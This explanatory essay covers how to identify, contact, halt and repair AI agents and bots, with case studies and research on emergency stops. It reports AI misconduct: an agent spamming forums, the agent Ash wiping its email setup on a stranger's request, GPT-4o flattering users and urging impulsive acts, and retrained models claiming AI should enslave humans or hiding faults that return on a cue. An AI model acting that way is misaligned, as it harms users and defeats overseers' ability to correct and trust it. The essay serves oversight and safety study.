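An account name can identify an agent on one website, but the same agent may use other names elsewhere. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The identifier comes with information such as past incidents and the documentation of the underlying system. In one of their scenarios, an agent that recommends things to its user starts spamming discussion forums and overloading other services:

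1. The agent has given each service its identifier.
2. The services notice the trouble, block the agent, and report it to the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users.
3. The deployer receives several reports about the same identifier and investigates.
4. It can then shut the agent down and notify the user.

Without the shared identifier, each service could cancel the agent's access to its own system, but the agent could keep operating on other services. An identifier can also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. If ten sub-agents each make a few scam calls, investigators can trace all the calls to the same parent agent.

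Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer may not respond, and that they have not worked out how to give identifiers to agents that people run themselves, such as MJ Rathbun. They suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Users could still avoid it unless websites restricted agents without identifiers.

An identifier also has to lead to a person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests using it to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the connection to a legal person "identity binding". This involves checking who somebody is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing a name to everyone on the road. The proposal in *Who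 is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes an example agent profile with a separate identifier for the agent's owner.

There is little evidence yet on how well these schemes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described them as being at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

### What a signature proves

If an identifier is only a line of text, anyone can copy it. A bot can protect its identifier by signing its requests to websites. Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *HTTP Message Signatures*, set out the standard method, also known as RFC 9421:

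1. The owner creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. For each request, the bot chooses which parts to sign, such as the website's address and the page it wants. It computes a signature from those parts with the private key.
3. The website takes the same parts from the request it received and checks them against the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered a signed part on the way, the check fails.

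A valid signature answers fewer questions than a website's staff might expect.

| Question | What a valid signature shows |
| --- | --- |
| Who sent the request? | Someone with the private key, who may have stolen it |
| Has anyone changed the request? | Nobody has changed the signed parts. The message's content is protected only if the bot signed a digest (a short fingerprint) of it and the website checks the content against that digest |
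| Is it a new request? | Not by itself. An attacker can resend an old one unless the website checks its time limit or one-time number |
| Which human is responsible? | Nothing, unless another record connects the key to a person |
| Is the bot safe, and will anyone answer a complaint? | Nothing |

Backman and colleagues warn that a valid signature does not prove that the right party signed. An attacker can validly sign a request with their own key, so the website has to check that the key belongs to the bot it expects.

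The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has had a working group on signed bot requests since October 2025. The group planned to submit its authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026. In September it was still working on a draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026). According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group's charter excludes authenticating the person an agent acts for, tracking bots' reputations, and spotting bots that do not take part.

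A related proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), comes closer to Mowbray's first defence. A bot's owner publishes a small file on the web, called a "card", which can list the bot's name, purpose, keys, expected rate of requests and contact addresses. A registry is a list of these cards, much like Koster's list of robots, except that software can read it and check the keys.

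The contact field is optional, so a valid card may list no contact. The bot's owner also supplies the claims about its behaviour, and Guerreiro and colleagues tell websites not to treat them as verified. Having an outside body check the claims would help only if it checked them properly. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others. A simpler but useful test would be for a registry to message each contact address every month and mark the ones where no human replies.

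Even so, signed requests would improve the second link of the chain. A website could block one misbehaving bot without blocking other traffic from the same network, and could tell the owner which bot was at fault.

### Keeping someone on call

The European Union has stricter contact rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Its Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, requires such a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm also needs a way to halt the program.

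As adopted, the regulation covers most of the contact chain as well:

- The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order.
- Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
- Its compliance staff must have direct contact at all times with the people who can use the kill function, or be able to use it themselves.
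- Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the staff who monitor the algorithms at all times. The firm has to test these channels periodically, including its procedures for contact outside trading hours.

The third requirement ensures that whoever answers a complaint can also act on it. These rules would be hard to copy on an open website, because exchanges know every firm that trades on them, whereas GitHub's users did not know who ran MJ Rathbun. The rules also give regulators and markets, but not members of the public, a way to reach someone responsible. An ordinary bot owner can still copy two of the requirements easily, by ensuring that whoever is on call can halt the bot and by testing the phone numbers.

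A firm can pay people to work shifts. The owner of a forum bot may have to rely on a few volunteers, and whether they are enough depends on when each of them is available. Suppose the bot has three contacts, each of whom answers within ten minutes with probability 0.6. If their chances are independent and the forum's software calls all three at once, the chance that at least one answers in time is

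1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%.

If the three are always available or unavailable at the same times, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is only 60%.

Real volunteers fall somewhere in between. Suppose each sleeps for 8 hours a day and answers 90% of calls when awake, which again averages 60% (16/24 × 0.9). If all three sleep at the same time, somebody answers almost every call in the day and nobody answers at night. The average is about 67%, and adding a fourth volunteer with the same hours would barely change it. If they live in time zones eight hours apart, two of them are awake at any moment, and the chance is

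1 − 0.1² = 99%.

If three contacts sleep at different hours, the chance of reaching at least one of them can be higher than a calculation that treats their availability as independent would suggest. Owners should choose contacts for the hours they cover and check that they do not all depend on the same chat service, in case it goes down.

Calling the contacts one at a time, with ten minutes for each, lowers the chance of an answer in the first ten minutes back to 60%. At 30 deletions a minute, the bot would delete 600 posts before the third person was called. Calling everyone at once avoids that delay, but each person may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The first person to answer should press a button that tells the others someone has taken charge.

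### Privacy and harassment

An owner who publishes a name and phone number may receive threats as well as complaints. Shambaugh found clues to where MJ Rathbun's owner lived, but kept them to himself because he did not want to encourage a witch hunt. Chan and colleagues warn that tying agents to people's identities could discourage whistleblowers and lead to doxxing, the publication of someone's private details. A log of everything an agent does may also reveal a lot about its user.

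Somebody who wants a bot stopped needs to reach a person who can act, but does not need to know the owner's name. A shared address that forwards messages to whoever is on duty is enough. For cases that may end in court, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request it, and when.

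The intermediary could forward a complaint within seconds, even if it took weeks to decide whether to reveal a name. On GitHub, the complaint would go to the email address behind the account. But MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, so a complaint might have reached a mailbox that only the agent read. The intermediary should therefore check periodically that a human receives its messages.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to protect privacy by letting websites recognise wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a specific sender. This is reasonable for bots that only read public pages, where the worst they can usually do is overload the server. It would be a poor choice for a bot that publishes articles about people, because anyone it harmed would have nobody to contact.

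### Floods of complaints and false owners

Most complaints about a spam filter come from people whose posts it was right to remove. Suppose the forum bot's owner gets 10 complaints a day and has one real emergency a year. If every complaint made the owner's phone ring, they would soon turn the phone off.

It would be better to send ordinary complaints to a mailbox and ring the phone only when three different members complain within ten minutes. If ordinary complaints arrive independently, they will set off this alarm about three times a year. In the emergency, the bot deletes 30 harmless posts a minute. If a tenth of those deletions led to a complaint, three complaints would arrive each minute, and the phone would ring about a minute after people started complaining.

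Complaints are not really independent of each other. If three were enough to turn deletion off, a group of spammers would quickly learn to complain together. The alarm should therefore call a person, who decides whether to turn deletion off. A single serious complaint should also be able to trigger the call, because an agent that defames somebody may have only one victim.

Impersonators can exploit the contact system too. In the scheme Chan and colleagues propose, an attacker might attach someone else's identifier to their own agent, so that complaints go to an innocent owner. Signatures make this harder, and the owner can check each complaint against their own bot's log. Chan and colleagues warn against relying on an identifier as the only evidence of who did something.

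Other impostors may claim to own a bot in order to call off an investigation or obtain its controls. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the bot's accounts. The owner can pass this test and remain anonymous, but an agent that replies to strangers might post the key simply because someone asked it to. A stronger test would be to ask the supposed owner to halt the bot for ten minutes at an agreed time, since the complainant is looking for someone who can stop it, whoever they are.

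An impostor may also address the bot directly. The agent Ash wiped its own email setup at the request of someone who was not its owner. A complaint channel that feeds messages to the model would let any stranger make similar requests, which is another reason to send complaints to a person.

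## Who may use the emergency controls

Suppose a member of the forum's staff has a friend who sells phone cases. Every Friday evening, the staff member turns off the bot's deletion for an hour so that the friend's adverts stay up. The owner provided that switch so that staff could stop the bot from deleting harmless posts, but it also lets them protect adverts that the bot would otherwise delete.

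Mowbray discusses this conflict because a reviewer of her paper pointed it out. She gives the example of staff who want to collect sensitive information about users without their consent, perhaps because the community is run by a government or by a company that wants marketing data. Little Italy had already banned a user who built a bot to spy on others and then misused the private conversations he overheard. If staff could reprogramme any bot, they could make a popular one spy on its users, who would keep talking to it as before.

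### Disabling without rewriting

Mowbray proposes letting staff disable groups of a bot's actions, or the whole bot, but not reprogramme it. She also proposes making staff democratically accountable to the users, which matters most when a staff member has deliberately built a harmful bot.

The technical limit works well against spying, because nobody can make a bot forward private messages by turning off things it already does. It works badly against the phone-case seller's friend, because the harm there comes from what the bot has stopped doing. At worst, staff with this power can return the forum to how it was before it had a bot. That may be worse than it sounds if the human moderators left once the bot took over their work.

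The limit also restrains only people who cannot reach the code another way. A MOO's administrators could usually change any object in the database, whatever switches a bot's programmer had provided. A company that runs a website has similar power because it controls the servers. Only accountability can restrain people with this access, and it depends on who employs them. Members can vote out a volunteer, but if a company employs the staff, members who object can do little except complain or leave.

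To keep people accountable, the enforcement point should also log who used each switch, when, and for what stated reason, and members should be able to read the log. For example, if someone turned off deletion for an hour every Friday, the pattern would look odd to members within a month.

### Speed and scope for abuse

The forum could grant emergency powers in several ways. The table assumes, as before, that the faulty bot deletes 30 harmless posts a minute. It also assumes that members notice within two minutes, because the posts are theirs, and that two staff members need 35 minutes to agree on a code change and install it.

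| Who may act | Correction time | Posts lost | What somebody with bad motives could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any member may halt the bot | 4 minutes | 120 | Halt it whenever they want to post spam |
| Staff may disable deletion | 8 minutes | 240 | Protect a friend's adverts until someone reads the log |
| Two staff must approve a rewrite | 35 minutes | 1,050 | Change anything, with an accomplice or a colleague who approves without reading |
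| Only the owner may rewrite | 30 minutes, if the owner answers | 900 | Change anything, alone |

The power to stop a bot is the quickest to use and can be abused in the fewest ways, while the owner's power to rewrite it can be abused in the most. A forum can therefore let many people stop a bot but very few change it. Two staff members are slower than an owner who knows the code, but they can still act when the owner is away for the weekend.

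A stop button that anyone may press can still go unused. Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One comparison cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but a reminder costs very little.

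Operators may avoid publicising emergency buttons because people could misuse them. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its buttons, for fear of pranks, until a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing. Greater Anglia, a British train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

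Railways separate the alarm from the brake. On current British carriages, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Similarly, any employee at a California oil refinery may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

The forum could copy this by letting any member raise an alarm that slows the bot to 3 deletions a minute and calls the staff. A spammer who abused the alarm would only slow the removal of spam for a few minutes. The alarm should confirm at once that staff have received it. In 2013, passengers in a smoky train at Holland Park on the London Underground pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

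### Wikipedia's rules for bots

English Wikipedia has run a system of this kind for years. Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to have its own account, with its owner's account prominently named on the bot's page. The owner must get approval for each task before the bot performs it:

1. The owner describes exactly what the bot will do and shows that other editors want it done.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with programming experience whom the community has approved, usually allows a short trial. The owner checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
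3. Other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task.

The owner may fix small faults without seeking approval again, but usually needs to file a new request for a completely new task. For example, a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs another approval to remove deleted files. Wikipedia therefore limits what the owner may add, whereas Mowbray was concerned mainly with limiting the staff. By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, which limits it to 160 bad edits in eight minutes.

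An editor with a minor complaint about a bot writes to its owner and assumes good faith. If the bot is causing significant trouble, or the owner hasn't replied and the trouble continues, the editor looks on the bot's page for a stop button or a way to disable the faulty task, and then discusses the problem with the owner. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor asks the administrators to block the bot and must tell its owner about the request. Administrators, who are volunteer editors with extra powers, may block any bot that lacks approval or breaks the terms of its approval.

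The stop button works only if the bot's own code does, because the bot has to read its stop page and act on what it finds there. Wikipedia's software enforces a block, so a block works even if the bot's code is faulty, but it stops every task the account performs. The bot's owner can protect the stop page so that only some editors can change it, which moves the bot from the first row of the table above towards the second.

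Neither power lets anyone else rewrite the bot. This arrangement is close to what Mowbray recommended, and most of the process happens on public pages where other editors can object. An administrator could still block a rival's bot out of spite, but would have to defend the decision to colleagues. The policy is a set of rules, so it gives no figures for how quickly bots are blocked or how many blocks are mistakes.

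Some bots have administrators' powers, which makes them more dangerous. Their owners must be administrators and should shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. If an owner loses those powers, the bot normally loses them too.

When a bot takes orders from other editors, the policy requires a hard-to-fake check of their identity and public disclosure of who gave each order. Stop commands need the same check, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners.

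### The Grok instruction change

Limits on outsiders do not prevent misuse by people inside the organisation that owns the bot. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the next day that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for such changes, but the person had bypassed it.

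xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The added checks matter most because without them an employee could skip the review. The system that installs new instructions has to reject any version that a second person hasn't approved. Publishing the bot's instructions helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only if the published text matches what the bot is using. The monitoring team shortens the time it takes to notice a bad change.

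Two months later, an update revived Grok's old instructions. A review of the instruction file alone would not have caught this, because the change was in other code. Approval therefore has to cover all the text that reaches the model, whichever program assembles it.

Requiring a second approver also delays overnight repairs. The owner can reduce the delay by applying Mowbray's distinction to employees, requiring two people to add an instruction but only one to restore the last approved version.

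### Four questions and 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor, argues that rules about stopping a machine have to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The forum bot's switches determine what can be stopped, and the staff's powers determine who may stop it. The forum still has to decide how many complaints justify turning deletion off, and whether staff may act on what members tell them or must wait for the owner to read the log. Anyone who sees danger on an escalator knows enough to act, but an AI agent's developer, owner and users each know only part of what is happening, and often none of them can stop all of it.

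To find out what happens in practice, Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one separately under fixed instructions. After he removed the incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them (80%).

Organisations stopped the system in most of the other 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical control inside the system stopped it in only 32.

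In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the bot, somebody could have used a stop but didn't. Perez divides the other 632, where a stop was possible, into cases where the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, and cases where somebody would have had to build it.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
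| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. It stayed in use for years after people had documented its errors and racial skew, because nobody had clear authority to withdraw it. The systems closest to the bots discussed here are those that acted by themselves over several steps. In the 35 cases involving such systems, authority was missing in only 5, while the technology to stop the system was missing in 30. The numbers are small, but they suggest that most owners of such bots need to build a working emergency control before they debate who may use it.

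The 80% of incidents without a stop include some in which people did act, because Perez did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. They also include harms that ended in an instant, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Like other collections of reported incidents, the database also contains few cases in which someone prevented harm without attracting attention.

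The coding also has weaknesses. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed, he changed the coding of 5. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reason differently.

The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on one instruction. Perez told the models to count AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority, although he accepts that reliably screening such content in advance isn't technically feasible. Both models cited this instruction in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Counting all 249 as technical gaps instead would cut the share missing authority from 80% to 41%. Recoding them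 all is extreme, but it shows that the result for informational harms depends partly on how the categories are defined. The result for physical harms depends on this much less.

Perez also lists the May 2025 Grok episode as one of only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. xAI's simpler explanation is that a person had changed the instructions.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, which he defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop.

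| Law | Who may or must act | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The system's provider builds in a stop, and the organisation using the system suspends its use | It has reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The provider stops the content, and regulators may suspend the service | The provider discovers illegal content, or refuses to make corrections |
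| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider limits or stops the service, and regulators may order a stop | A major security threat appears, or the provider refuses to make corrections |
| Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | People's lives or bodies are in imminent danger |
| Korea's AI law | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | An investigation has found one |
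| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies may require this | A serious incident occurs |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

Only the EU act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop the AI system itself while it is running. The others mostly provide for stopping a service or one customer's use of it. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. Perez found no developer's framework that provided for halting a model already in operation. OpenAI's 35-second limit for research jobs, published a month later, goes further but does not cover the products the public uses.

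The EU act's stop duties apply to what it calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or education. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign those people and monitor how the system works. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may still create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

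These duties leave a gap. An employer can suspend a faulty recruitment system in its own offices but cannot stop other employers from using it. The national authority can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, but has no power to press the stop button itself.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

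The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses the act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The amended text of *Article 113* applies the earlier date to the part of the act that contains both stop duties. A bot that moderates a hobby forum would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to settle these questions without guidance from the act.

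### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. Only a few organisations that work on cyber-defence or run infrastructure received Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

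Anthropic clearly had the technical means to cut off access. The dispute was over Perez's other three questions. The government used an unpublished export-control order. It cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

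The switch also could not single out the users the order covered, so Americans lost access although the order did not mention them. Any agent that depended on Fable 5 would have stopped too, unless its owner had another model ready. To obey the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality beforehand, which would have meant collecting sensitive information from a very large number of people in case such an order came.

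A switch that blocked only the dangerous kind of request would have suited the problem better. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. In the government's defence, that filter did not exist when the model was withdrawn on 12 June. But the case for the halt would have been much stronger if the government had published its evidence and said from the start what Anthropic had to fix.

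### Wrongful halts

A needless halt also harms people, though the harm is usually harder to see. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

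Stopping a machine can also kill people if whoever stops it doesn't know what depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, shut down a burning locomotive at the head of a parked oil train. They had the authority to stop the engine and followed the railway's instructions, but they didn't know that it was supplying the air brakes that helped to hold the train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

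A simple calculation shows how sure an operator should be before halting. Let *p* be the chance that the bot is faulty, *H* the harm a halt prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the halt if it isn't. Halting is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose turning deletion off for an hour lets 40 spam posts stay up if the bot is healthy, and saves 1,800 good posts if it is faulty. Even if a spam post left up for an hour is as bad as losing a good post, staff should turn deletion off once the chance of a fault passes 40/1,840, or about 2%. For a bot that sends out ambulances, a needless halt might do as much harm as the fault. In that case, staff should halt it only if a fault is more likely than not, unless people can take over its work at once.

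Under the forum's low threshold, staff will halt the bot even when the chance of a fault is just above 2%, and about 98% of those halts will turn out to be needless. An owner who judges staff by their false alarms will teach them to wait too long. It is fairer to ask whether each halt was reasonable given what staff knew at the time, and to record late halts as well as needless ones.

People affected by a halt also need a quick way to challenge it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 and not enacted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Keeping the order in force makes sense when the system is dangerous, but a company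 stopped by mistake would lose several days' business.

### Who decides on restarting

Permission to halt a bot shouldn't automatically include permission to restart it. People may have to halt a bot on suspicion, because waiting for proof could allow too much harm. Before restarting it, they have had a chance to investigate, so they can ask for better evidence.

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, aviation regulators grounded the model before anyone had established the cause. China acted on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March. The US order set no date for the aircraft's return, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez notes that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the end of the accident investigation.

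Wikipedia editors can request a review of a bot's approval. The bot may then lose its approval or keep it under new conditions. The community therefore has a say in whether the bot resumes its task, even though only the owner can repair it.

The forum's owner wants the bot back and may trust the repair too readily, while the staff member who halted it may want to be proved right. It would be better for the owner to explain the repair and for another staff member who took no part in the halt to test it on the copy of the forum. Deletion should resume only if both agree, and at a reduced rate.

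That rule gives staff a veto, which they could abuse by refusing indefinitely. Perez proposes that a government's emergency orders should lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. Restarting a bot automatically would be dangerous, because the fault may still be there when the period ends. Instead, the deadline can pass the decision to other people. If the owner and the tester have not agreed within three days, the forum's members could vote, using the switch log and the test results. Deletion would stay off until they had decided.

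## When the bot has learned its behaviour

Suppose the forum's owner replaces the bot's written spam rule with a model trained on 50,000 old posts, some of which the moderators had deleted. Most of the deleted posts contained phone numbers, so the model learned to treat a phone number as a sign of spam. The bot now deletes notices about lost cats because they contain phone numbers. The owner can see the mistake but, like the programmer of the thieving bot Gnagna, can't look up the reason.

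A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input to calculate an output. Large language models have billions of weights. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. If the bot learns to delete posts with phone numbers, programmers can't stop it by removing a line of code, because nobody wrote one. The habit comes from the combined effect of many weights, which also help the bot recognise real spam.

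### Six fixes, roughly from fastest to slowest

The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from the ChatGPT rollback.

| Fix | Time needed | What it fixes | Side effects | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Behaviour the model can change when told to | The model may ignore the instruction or overdo it | Repeat the requests that went wrong, and some ordinary ones |
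| Filter inputs or outputs | Minutes for an existing filter, days or weeks for a new one | Harm that a program can recognise | Some harmless requests fail, and the model behind the filter is no better | Reword the bad requests, and count how many good ones the filter blocks |
| Roll back the model | Minutes for a small bot, about a day for ChatGPT | Faults that the latest update introduced | The update's improvements go too | Run the old model with today's instructions and data |
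| Clear or restore memory | Minutes with a saved copy, hours to pick out bad entries | False or harmful notes the bot has stored | Useful notes made since the copy disappear | Start a new session and raise the same subject |
| Retrain | Minutes to days of computing, plus the time to collect examples | Habits that affect many answers | Unrelated behaviour may change, and the fault may only be hidden | Test with prompts that resemble the bad training data as well as ordinary ones |
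| Edit the weights | Often minutes for the edit, then a full retest | Single facts | Nearby facts change, and damage builds up over many edits | Rephrase and reverse the question, then test everything else |

Editing comes last because an edited model needs as much testing as a retrained one, even though the calculation is quick. Editing also requires access to the weights, which bot owners usually don't have if they rent the model from a company.

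The spam model cannot read instructions, so the forum's quickest fix is a filter. Within minutes, the enforcement point can start blocking all deletions in the lost-pets section while the owner looks for a better repair. New filters take longer. According to Perez's dates, Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 took up to 19 days.

With a language model, the owner can start by changing the instructions. If the bot can edit its own instruction file, as MJ Rathbun could, the owner should lock the file first so that the change lasts. If the owner clears the bot's memory while the model still has the unwanted behaviour, the bot may soon write the same notes again, so it is better to fix the model first or stop the bot writing to memory.

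### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then on 2 May a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives the timeline.

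| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

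OpenAI finished the rollback about four days after it finished the release, and it took roughly half of that time to notice the problem. It sent out the new instructions at least a day before the rollback was complete. OpenAI says they were meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but it gives no measurements of how well they worked. The rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

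In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

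OpenAI could not remove only the thumbs-up signal, because training had already mixed its effects into the weights. Going back to the old version meant giving up the update's other intended improvements, such as fresher data. Rolling back the model also doesn't change what ChatGPT has stored about each user. OpenAI had seen this memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common.

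Several expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

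### Retraining can spread a fault or hide it

Retraining changes the habit itself, but a small set of examples can change far more than the behaviour they demonstrate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment about it. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

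It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were like this, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment".

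Training on secure code did not have this effect. At first sight, training on the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. Stopping the training early did not look like a remedy, because the coding habit and the wider harm did not develop at clearly separate times.

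These examples were deliberately bad, whereas an owner repairing a bot would use good ones. The results for good examples are encouraging at first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

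Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such a repair can hide the fault. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model then gave almost no bad answers to the usual questions. When they asked the same questions but requested answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% of the answers were bad, while GPT-4o without the extra training gave no bad answers. The prompt looked enough like the insecure coding tasks to bring the old behaviour back.

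A rate of 0.41% is easy to miss in testing. If a tester asks 100 questions that contain the cue, the chance of seeing no bad answer is 0.9959¹⁰⁰, or about 66%. The tester needs about 730 such questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and questions without the cue don't help.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hides much more of the bad behaviour. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to 22% of questions in the coding format but almost none in the ordinary format. GPT-4.1 models trained on the class-teaching examples, which had seemed harmless, also gave bad answers 7% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

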